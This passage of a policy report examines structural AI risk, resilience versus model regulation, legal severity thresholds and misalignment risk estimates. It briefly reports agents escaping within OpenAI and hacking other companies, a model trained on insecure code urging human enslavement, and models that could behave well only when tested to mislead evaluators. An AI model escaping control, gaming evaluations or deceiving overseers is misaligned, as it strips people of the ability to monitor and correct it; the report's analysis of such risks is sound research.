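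Collective action sometimes works. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as a case where countries overcame the incentive to leave the sacrifice to others. But those countries agreed on what the harm was and could measure it.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

A basic assumption behind structural risk is that agents can each serve their own user reasonably well and still leave the group worse off. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this with AI agents in 77 simulated scenarios. In each one, several users wanted a share of something scarce. Either a single agent, the coordinator, acted for all of them, or each user had their own agent and the agents could message one another. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, one of the five models tested.

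| Shared resource | Coordinator | Separate agents | Separate agents after a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | Better than the coordinator for groups of four or eight, with a lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| Time to check and merge code before a release | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | 97%, with a lead, a priority order and a decision on what to drop |
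| Clinic calendar | 84% of urgent cases handled properly | 71% | 95%, with stricter booking instructions |
| Group order or booking | Met one user's special request about twice as often as separate agents | See left | 73% of failed runs succeeded when agents had to read their messages before paying, against 46% when simply repeated |

With the computing budget, the agents seemed to leave the hard choices to one another. As groups of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. At the clinic, the calendar was full, so an agent had to move a routine appointment to fit in an urgent patient, but Opus 5's agents often booked the patient for a later day. In 80 per cent of the missed cases where a patient's details arrived in several calls, at least one agent had all the necessary facts by the end.

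Other failures were ordinary malfunctions. In the group bookings, agents often paid before they received a message containing the special request. Opus 5's agents also made unfounded claims about people in 58 per cent of runs, according to an AI judge whose ratings Paliskara and colleagues didn't check against human judgements. Some of the gap may just reflect poor teamwork, since Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone.

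A second simulation isolates the group effect more cleanly. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete using shared resources. Each agent's instructions included a number. The researchers used the same set of instructions in two ways, giving the agents in each group either all the same number or all different ones. With the model Sol, groups completed an average of 5.12 jobs with a shared number and 7.25 with different numbers. Yet the agents chose one of the resources almost equally often in both cases, 160 and 158 times out of 216, so a tester who examined them one at a time would have seen almost no difference. Different numbers didn't help every model, and one called Haiku made the same choice regardless.

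Simulations like these can show that a mechanism is possible, because researchers can change one thing and keep the rest the same, but not how common it is outside the laboratory. Paliskara and colleagues built their scenarios so that users would compete, and their users never complained, changed provider or rewrote the rules. Each run also covered a short episode and then started afresh, so losses could not build up. The study therefore supports the idea of structural risk much more than that of accumulation.

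Its fixes give some reason to hope that these problems can be corrected. Most were simple, and some made separate agents perform better than the coordinator. But someone had to be in a position to impose them, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared workspaces may have no such person. Using one agent for everyone would also be a poor solution for a whole society, since it would bring back the dangers of depending on a single model.

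### What would count as evidence

A theory of slow decline can be hard to refute because its supporters can interpret worsening conditions as the start of the decline and improving conditions as prosperity that hides it. Kulveit and colleagues expect relative disempowerment to look like prosperity at first, so economic growth can't count as evidence against their theory, and they need to name other observations that would.

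Kulveit and colleagues propose several measurements, including the share of national income that goes to workers, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, the share of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of new laws. In January 2025, they put American workers' share of income at around 60 per cent, where it had been for over a century. A lasting fall would fit their argument, but it would also fit a future in which people live comfortably on dividends and vote as effectively as ever. Most of these figures measure how much AI does, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to tell useful help from a loss of influence.

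More direct tests would look at the three premises:

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Harms make one another worse | Where AI use is high, a rise in one harm, such as fraud, more often leads to another, such as distrust of banks | Harms rise and fall separately, or one makes another less likely |
| Recovery is too slow | Societies take longer to get over similar failures as AI use grows | Recovery takes the same time or less |
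| Correction fails | Governments that rely less on taxing wages become less responsive to voters | They stay as responsive, and courts and elections keep ending harmful uses |

Even these comparisons could mislead. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, warn that someone who becomes lonelier while using a chatbot may be using it because they are lonely. Averages can also hide opposite effects. One study of adolescents found that some felt better when they used social media, some felt worse and the rest felt no different. And a change isn't a harm just because AI caused it, since people often ask for advice in order to change. Li and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the bad outcome they are looking for, and then examine how it relates to AI use.

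Permanence is even harder to test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have little influence now and no realistic way to regain it. Researchers could try to measure how much influence people have now, but they could only forecast whether people could ever get it back.

Timing makes all of this harder. In the simple model, damage after two years is 19 units if it will eventually level off at 50, and 24 if it will grow forever. Real data on trust or political influence would probably be too noisy to tell those apart. After five years the figures are 35 and 60, which are clearly different, but 60 is also the most damage the society in the example can bear.

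## The view that risk lies in uses and institutions, not in models

A society that repairs damage quickly ends up with less of it, even if AI keeps causing new damage at the same rate. Some researchers think governments should concentrate on speeding up repair, and that trying to make models safe has limited benefits. *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that, with a few exceptions, nobody can tell whether a model is safe by studying the model alone. Safety depends on who uses the model, what they use it for and what protections are in place.

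### What a model can't see

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a friendly email telling an accountant that a deadline is close and the details are in the attached file. If the file is a real schedule, this is ordinary office correspondence, but if it contains malicious software, the email is phishing, an attempt to trick someone into opening a harmful file or link. The model produces the same text in both cases and has no access to the attachment. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a provider could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

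They make a similar point about biological weapons. In their view, information about pathogens is already on the internet, and the hard parts are getting the materials, keeping cells alive in a laboratory and spreading the pathogen. Most questions an attacker would ask along the way are ordinary bioengineering questions. Disinformation is also hard to block, because a propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later.

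The email example is the most convincing, because the harmless and criminal requests can be identical. The biology example is weaker, because a long series of questions about making one virus spread more easily isn't ordinary bioengineering, and a model could refuse to answer them while still helping with most laboratory work. Refusing also does society less harm in some areas than in others. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a provider may reasonably block all nude images because its model can't check whether the person shown has consented. They also accept that some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used.

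AI agents have weakened the argument somewhat since 2024. When a single agent finds the accountant's address, writes the email, builds the malicious file and sends them, it has information about every step of the attack. The attacker can still give each step to a separate agent, but that takes more work.

The essay is also narrower than its title suggests, because it is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude overreliance on flawed medical or legal advice, and say that studying models makes sense there. The faulty medical update belongs in this category, since its answer about the two medicines is wrong for everyone who asks and the provider can correct it. Their argument therefore gives regulators little reason to ignore the model when the danger is a fault in it that affects many users.

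### Defences close to the target

Email scanners and lists of malicious websites can catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse at points like these, where attackers try to use a model's output. For example, a bank could phone a customer before paying a new recipient, and a laboratory supplier could check who is ordering dangerous materials.

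Such protections can determine whether a harm stays local. In a country where two people must approve every large payment, large numbers of convincing fake invoices are mostly a nuisance. In a country where one person can approve a payment alone, criminals using the same model could rob thousands of companies in a week. A regulator who tested only the model would miss this difference.

Safety engineers have traditionally assessed systems for specific uses. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, whereas work on the most advanced AI models usually considers dangers apart from any specific use. Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, objects that the Act assumes a link between a model's capabilities and systemic risk without demonstrating it, and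 overlooks the institutions that affect whether harm occurs. Carey makes a closely related complaint that systems built on a model escape the Act's systemic-risk category.

Narayanan and Kapoor still give providers the important job of looking for misuse after it has happened. They think this is much easier than judging each request as it arrives, because one account may have made hundreds of requests that the provider can assess together. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a phisher, and a phisher is 1.05 times as likely as an honest marketer to send each request the provider sees. After one request, the chance that the account belongs to a phisher is only about 1 in 9,500. After 200 requests, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, and the chance is 63 per cent.

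These numbers are invented, and treating every request as independent evidence exaggerates the gain. But the calculation shows how a provider could have good reason to investigate an account even if no single email looked suspicious. The method fails when attackers run a downloaded model on their own computers, because no provider can see their requests.

### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor developed their position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly and so set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical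 trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues would look for ways to make the trials faster rather than protect existing institutions from all change.

They also call resilience, the ability to withstand harm and adapt to it, the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want society's safety to depend on keeping those models away from attackers.

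The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also by Kapoor and Narayanan, supports this with the history of computer security. Early internet worms, programs that spread between computers, caused billions of dollars in damage, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. People responded by improving browsers and operating systems, repairing flaws faster and paying those who reported them, without restricting access to the internet. Later, anyone could download automated tools that found flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools mostly helped defenders, who had better access to their own systems.

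Kapoor and Narayanan think the alternative, keeping dangerous abilities from spreading, is brittle because it relies on a single barrier. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. To maintain the barrier, a government would have to restrict downloadable models and might end up controlling what researchers can publish.

The history is encouraging mainly for defenders who are good at repairing software. A browser company can fix a flaw once and send the repair to all its users, while a small hospital may have old equipment and nobody to install it. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended.

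Kapoor and Narayanan's two main claims are also in tension. They acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. But if organisations change slowly, hospitals will probably be slow to improve their security as well as to adopt AI. Slow change may therefore leave criminals more time to attack, even as it gives workers time to adjust.

### *The Conscience Fallacy*

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, also objects to treating the model as the source of danger, but first asks who is responsible when it misbehaves. Singhal answers the common claim that such a model has "gone rogue" by arguing that its judgement comes from people, including those who produced its training data, ranked its answers and wrote the principles it follows. Developers also decide how capable a model must be before they add particular safeguards. Singhal uses the French sociologist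 Bruno Latour's example of a speed bump, which keeps slowing drivers down long after the engineer has left.

The "conscience fallacy" is the belief that a system is safe because its developers have given the model a conscience. Singhal distinguishes security from safety. Security means keeping something within limits its owner has chosen, while safety means that society will tolerate the risk from the whole system. A gun in a locked safe is secure, but whether people are safe from guns also depends on laws, training and social norms. By this standard, developers' safety frameworks mostly provide security, because the developer selects the risks, sets the limits and judges whether its own precautions are good enough.

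This is a strong criticism of letting providers decide how much risk is acceptable, as the Code of Practice largely does. It is less convincing as an account of why models misbehave. Singhal accepts that training can produce behaviour that none of the contributors expected, and mentions an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure computer code. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and asserted that AI should enslave humans. Knowing who chose the code doesn't explain why training on it had these effects, and anyone who wants to prevent a repeat still has to study the model.

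Singhal and the Princeton researchers also give regulators opposite advice. Narayanan and Kapoor want more defences around the people and organisations that attackers target. Singhal wants national oversight of training data, and would make developers that keep their methods secret prove that their model didn't cause a reported harm. That would mean much heavier regulation of providers. Singhal regards safeguards on models as necessary but not sufficient, and leaves open how well they work.

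### Why regulate providers at all?

*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), the most direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place of use. Cullen thinks blanket rules against either kind don't help anyone choose between them.

Sector regulators can act only against organisations they oversee. A health authority can inspect a hospital that uses AI carelessly and revoke its licence, but it has neither power over a terrorist group. Governments can protect likely targets and control the sale of dangerous materials, but these measures do not prevent attackers from getting a model's help.

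No outside deployer was involved in the incidents of summer 2026. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), who believe superhuman AI would kill everyone, report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that agents began escaping within OpenAI in May and hacking other companies in July. The model was still being tested, so a hospital or bank regulator could have done little about it. Better security at the companies under attack might have stopped it, but only its developer could have kept it from getting out.

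Providers are also much easier to count. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a training compute threshold that would rise over time, so that governments would examine only a few of the most advanced systems before their release. Regulators could also consider use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a threshold based on the number of commercial users could identify models that many businesses depend on.

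Resilience, by contrast, requires work from thousands of schools, hospitals and local agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that it needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and that the US federal government isn't known for doing these things well. They use this to explain why resilience has been neglected, but it is also a reason to doubt that governments will act in time.

Few people on either side want to rely on one approach alone. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, recommends rules for the most advanced systems to complement rules on particular uses. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which is about models that anyone can download, calls for societies to prepare for misuse while still trying to reduce the danger at its source. The harder choice is where to put limited money and political effort, which depends largely on how fast defenders can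 adapt and how much harm a provider can prevent.

### How fast can defenders adapt?

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it becomes widely available. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner supports modest delays in releasing models to lengthen the buffer, but thinks trying to contain an ability forever is a mistake. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a powerful gaming chip a couple of years later.

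If defenders need longer than the buffer to adapt, they are exposed for the difference. The table uses invented adaptation times and an initial buffer of six months.

| Defender | Months needed to adapt | Months exposed | If providers delay release by six months | If defenders adapt twice as fast | With both measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water company | 12 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
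| Small hospital | 24 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 0 |

With these numbers, the bank needs neither measure, either one is enough for the water company, and the hospital needs both. If another dangerous ability appeared every year and the hospital could deal with only one at a time, it would keep falling further behind.

The evidence on resilience is not very reassuring. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can protect it against the risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little evidence about which resilience measures work against AI risks. Funding for resilience is also small. Britain's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but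 AI resilience is only one of the causes that money will support.

One sector's recovery can also depend on another's. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept staff from getting to work. Similarly, a hospital with excellent computer security could still lose its water supply in a cyberattack if its water company had no such security.

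*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to assess a country's vulnerability and resilience to risks from advanced AI. A more direct test would be to warn hospitals and water companies about a new kind of attack each year and time how long they take to fix the weakness it exploits. If those times fell faster than the buffer shrank, the case for resilience would be much stronger.

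Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive at once, and doesn't apply the argument to AI that escapes human control. There might be no buffer in that case, because the newest model would be the attacker.

### How much can a provider prevent?

A provider can prevent less harm if other people can make its model, or a weaker model, more capable after release. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three main ways to do this. Users can let a model use more computation on each answer, connect it to better tools and software, or give it restricted data or equipment that its developer never had.

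A provider's tests before release can't cover everything outside groups might try with a model. One technique that uses more computation let a small model, Qwen3-4B, match larger reasoning models such as o3-mini. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw, and outside groups have since built similar systems.

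Rules on training compute have a related weakness. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) predicts that the advantage of very large models will shrink, because each increase in size brings a smaller improvement. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which models exist and who gets them becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and also hinders useful applications.

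But many of the most impressive systems, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, so the underlying model still matters a lot. Goemans and colleagues accept this and want to keep rules on models alongside other measures. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in how strict those rules are, but they also discuss stricter oversight of companies like their own.

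The best evidence would come from following attackers after a provider blocks them. The block has prevented a lot of damage if they give up or become much less successful, but very little if they switch to a downloadable model and do just as much damage. The result depends on the model's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do without it, which probably varies by type of attack. Older models already write persuasive phishing emails, so restricting a new one would do little to prevent phishing. Restricting a model that can find unknown flaws in a power grid's software could give the grid's operators several months to repair them, though this helps only if they make the repairs.

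## How severity is judged

If restricting a model gives power grid operators several months to make repairs before a possible attack, the restriction is probably worth some inconvenience to the model's other users. How much inconvenience is justified depends on how severe and how likely the attack is. Lawmakers and AI companies have set thresholds for severity, mostly in deaths and dollars, but they have had much less success with probability.

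### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to manage "catastrophic risk". The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to another law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

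Both states started with a higher threshold for the number of victims. A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier draft of SB 53 that required more than 100, and Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* gives 100 or more for the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. The dollar threshold stayed at about a billion. The lower victim threshold was probably a political compromise rather than a new estimate of what a society can bear.

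Any fixed threshold produces odd results for cases close to it. Fifty-one serious injuries qualify but fifty deaths do not, and a disaster with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage meets neither test because the law doesn't add them together. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also excludes falls in share prices from property damage, so a market crash could destroy a trillion dollars of share value without meeting the damage test.

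AI companies have used much higher figures. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A disaster that killed 500 people would be catastrophic under California law but would not meet OpenAI's definition. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave figures similar to OpenAI's as examples of a catastrophe. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relied on "critical capability levels", abilities at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards.

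These documents change often. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

The AI Act's threshold for a "serious incident" is far lower, and a single death meets it, because the purpose is to make companies report harm that has already happened. In Zacherl's edition of the Code of Practice, a provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It has fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, and for breaches of fundamental-rights law. These deadlines seem to reflect how fast a harm could spread more than how grave it is, since a provider has longer to report a death than a cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model.

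| Rule | People harmed | Financial damage | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (SB 53, RAISE Act) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | Developers must plan for the risk and publish their plans |
| Loss of control (RAISE Act) | One person dead or injured | None required | Report within 72 hours |
| Serious incident (Code of Practice) | One person dead or seriously harmed | "Serious" property damage, with no figure | Report within 2 to 15 days |
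| Severe harm (OpenAI, April 2025) | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | The company applies its own safeguards |

### Fifty-one deaths in seventeen months

The words "single incident" exclude most harm that builds up slowly. Suppose a popular chatbot's bad answers contribute to three suicides a month. After 17 months, 51 people have died. That would count as a catastrophe if they had died in one incident, but it doesn't because each death is a separate incident.

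The faulty medical update is less clear, because New York's act doesn't define "incident". A lawyer could argue that releasing the update was one incident with hundreds of victims. The update would still fail the test, because the definition covers only three kinds of conduct:

- Expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- A cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
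- Escape from the control of the model's developer or user.

Wrong advice about two medicines is none of these, however many people die.

The single-incident test is sensible partly because almost any product with a billion users will eventually contribute to fifty deaths, as any popular car does. If deaths were added up over time, every widely used model would count as catastrophic. A single incident also gives developers a specific scenario to prepare for, and other laws can deal with dangerous products. A test based on deaths per million users could account for slow harm without treating a model as catastrophic just because many people use it, but someone would have to establish which deaths the model caused.

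The Code's reporting rules handle slow harm somewhat better. Each death can require its own report, which must include any related patterns the provider has found while monitoring the model. The AI Office could therefore learn of the three suicides a month, but only if the provider connects them to its model.

### Scores, matrices and distributions

The Code requires providers to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, in a format they choose. A score may be a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical". A matrix gives probability and impact separately, either in words or as ranges, with probability in percentages and impact in euros. A probability distribution shows how likely each level of harm is.

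This freedom makes it hard to compare companies. Suppose one provider rates its cyber risk as "moderate", while another reports a 1 to 10 per cent chance of €1 billion to €10 billion in damage. The AI Office couldn't tell which model was more dangerous. Even the second estimate is vague, because the expected damage could be anywhere from €10 million (1 per cent of €1 billion) to €1 billion (10 per cent of €10 billion).

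A distribution contains the most information. For example, it would distinguish the thousand clinics that fail separately from the thousand that fail together. But a company can draw a smooth curve through a handful of guesses, and the curve may look more scientific than the word "moderate" even though it is based on the same evidence.

Under the Code, whether a provider may release a model depends mainly on risk tiers, which the provider must define by what a model can do. A tier for cyber offence might begin, for instance, where a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Providers may add estimates of risk to these definitions, but they can't use them in place of capabilities.

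Tiers also have to be measurable, which is probably why they are based on what a model can do rather than on expected harm. A provider can test before release whether its model can break into a network. Expected harm also depends on how many people will attempt an attack and how well their targets defend themselves, and the provider can't test either. If the limit were 100 expected deaths, a company could get its model under the limit just by assuming fewer attackers.

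However, a tier is a poor guide to how much harm will follow. Two models with the same hacking ability belong in the same tier, even if one has a thousand vetted customers and anyone can download the other. The Code's margin for error partly makes up for this, since it must allow for the possibility that the tests missed some of the model's abilities, that the model will improve, or that users will get around its safeguards.

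### Two ways to lose a thousand lives

Suppose one model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills a million people. Another is certain to contribute to 1,000 deaths, spread evenly over ten years. Both have the same expected toll:

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 deaths

There is a good case for treating a model that might cause a disaster and a model that causes slow harm alike if the expected number of deaths is the same. Each death is equally bad, and a member of the public has the same chance of dying from either model. Governments also deal with many risks at once, so one that spends more to prevent an expected death from a disaster than from a slow harm will save fewer lives on average than it could have with the same money.

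One objection is that a society can recover from 100 deaths a year much more easily than from a million deaths at once. If overcrowded hospitals added 200,000 deaths to the disaster, its expected toll would rise to 1,200. The objection is therefore a reason to count knock-on deaths, which is compatible with using expected harm. Slow harm also leaves time to act. If regulators noticed the pattern after two years and stopped it, 200 people would die instead of 1,000, although the deaths are certain in the example.

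Heavy-tailed losses are another reason for caution. A risk is heavy-tailed if rare, very large events account for much of the total harm. In the table's hypothetical cases, every incident kills between one and a million people, but the cases differ in how quickly incidents become rarer as they get larger.

| Incidents at least ten times as deadly are | Share of expected deaths from incidents that kill more than 1,000 |
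|---|---|
| 100 times rarer | 0.1% |
| 10 times rarer | 50% |
| About 3 times rarer | 97% |

A regulator can learn nearly everything from ordinary accidents if the top row applies. If the bottom row does, even years of accident reports would contain almost no information about the main danger, and the average number of deaths so far would probably be far below the true average. Nobody has enough data to know which row describes AI. Harm from misuse and loss of control seems more likely to be heavy-tailed than harm from wrong answers about medicines, because an epidemic or a cyberattack can keep spreading.

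Small probabilities are also very hard to check. If the disaster had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, there would be a 95 per cent chance of fifty years without it. It would take about 3,000 years without a disaster to be 95 per cent confident that the annual chance was no higher than 1 in 1,000, and the models would have changed long before then.

Uncertainty doesn't necessarily make the risk smaller. Suppose an event would kill a million people, and experts think chances of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 are equally plausible. The average is about 1 in 270, so the expected toll is almost 3,700 deaths, and nine-tenths of it comes from the most pessimistic estimate. This reasoning is easy to abuse. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, but nobody could rule out a chance of one in a billion, which would reduce the expected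 toll to eight.

On balance, a government has good reason to spend somewhat more on preventing the million-death disaster, mainly because society might not recover and later generations would bear some of the cost. But it shouldn't ignore the thousand slow deaths, because it can count those and check whether a safety measure reduces them, whereas it may never know whether it has halved a 1 in 1,000 chance of the disaster.

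### A trial with 153 novices

Evidence on probability is thin even for biological weapons, which researchers have studied more than most AI risks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners in a real laboratory. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and were given eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

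Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks, a difference that was not significant. In the group with AI, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, though this could also have been due to chance. The group with AI also got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

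The finding of "no significant difference" is weak reassurance because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they actually found, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

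The trial is also a poor guide to the models of late 2026, which are much more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. They studied novices, while a trained biologist may be better at spotting a model's mistakes and asking useful questions. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would be hard for a real attacker, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", in a reply reprinted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. (Uplift is the extra ability that people gain from a model.)

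Even a perfect trial would supply only part of what is needed to estimate the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people a year try to start an epidemic and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The annual chance of an epidemic is then about 1 in 1,000. If the trial's estimate applied to the whole attempt, AI would raise this to 1.4 in 1,000, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is fairly narrow compared with the uncertainty about how many people try and how likely each is to succeed without AI. If there were only one serious attacker a year, the risk would be a hundred times smaller, and the number of attackers can't be measured in a laboratory trial.

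### What Anthropic means by "low"

Misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, is even harder to quantify. Anthropic's August 2026 report mostly expresses probability in words. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that the company has failed to notice. It bases this conclusion on four claims, which draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training the current models received, and tests of those models. It rates the problem as "unlikely" on two of these grounds and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two.

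Whether four moderately reassuring arguments add up to a very reassuring one depends on how independent they are. Suppose "unlikely" means a 20 per cent chance and "somewhat unlikely" means 35 per cent, and that each judgement started from even odds. If the four kinds of evidence are independent, multiplying the odds gives a combined chance of just under 2 per cent:

(20/80) × (20/80) × (35/65) × (35/65) ≈ 0.018

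If they all share one weakness, the chance could still be close to 20 per cent. A model that recognises tests and behaves well only then could mislead testers in several of these areas at once. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, and rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had such hidden misalignment. The overall rating therefore depends heavily on hidden misalignment being rare, or on the models being too weak to do much damage.

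METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also concluded as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based this judgment mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples, omitted from the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence suggested.

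Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Their agreement is therefore useful mostly as a check on Anthropic's reasoning. It also goes out of date quickly, because a "low" rating that depends on a model's limited ability needs new support each time the company builds a stronger one.

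The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic's rating for misalignment rose from "very low" in the previous report to "low". The rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons also worsened, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its filters had a gap that went unnoticed by the company for eleven months. The earlier estimate had assumed protection that was partly missing. Wrong assumptions about safeguards can matter far more than whether an estimate is given as a score or a distribution.

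Capability thresholds are easier to test than probabilities, but experts can still disagree about whether a model has crossed one. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its "very low" rating for the risk from AI that automates AI research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to the same blog post, part of the difficulty is that Anthropic's best task-based tests had become too easy. Once a model passes nearly every task, the test can't show how much further the model's abilities go.

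### Elections, rights and other harms without a common unit

The Code also requires providers to consider risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, including harm to democratic processes, loss of privacy and discrimination. These harms are harder to measure than deaths or financial losses. The American definitions of catastrophe exclude them unless they also involve death, injury or property damage.

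Converting all harms into money would allow comparisons, but it can miss what is wrong with a harm. Suppose a model wrongly denies loans to 100,000 people because of their ethnic origin, and each loses €500. The total is €50 million, far below a billion-dollar threshold. If a billing error cost the same people the same amount, the total would be identical, though most people would consider the discrimination much worse.

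Harm to elections is difficult to judge for a different reason, because a shift in votes that changes the government in a close election would change nothing in a landslide. A regulator who looked only at the result would treat the same interference as a disaster in one country and as harmless in another, even though voters in both lost the same chance to make up their own minds. The provider also couldn't have known the margin when it released the model. Judging severity by the size and secrecy of the interference therefore seems fairer to the provider, while the result matters more for deciding what to do afterwards.

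Harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four specified risks, so providers need measurable tiers for it. They can measure persuasion, as in the experiments on basic income, but a shift of 21 points in people's answers isn't a measure of how bad the persuasion was, since a good teacher may cause the same shift. The tiers also have to take account of whether the model deceived people or hid what it was doing.

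The Code's reporting rule depends on whether someone has broken a law that protects fundamental rights, so it doesn't require measuring the harm. This test gives a clear answer in some cases, but a breach meets it whether it affects one person or a million. Regulators could also consider how many people the breach affected and how long it lasted, without converting the harm into an equivalent number of deaths.

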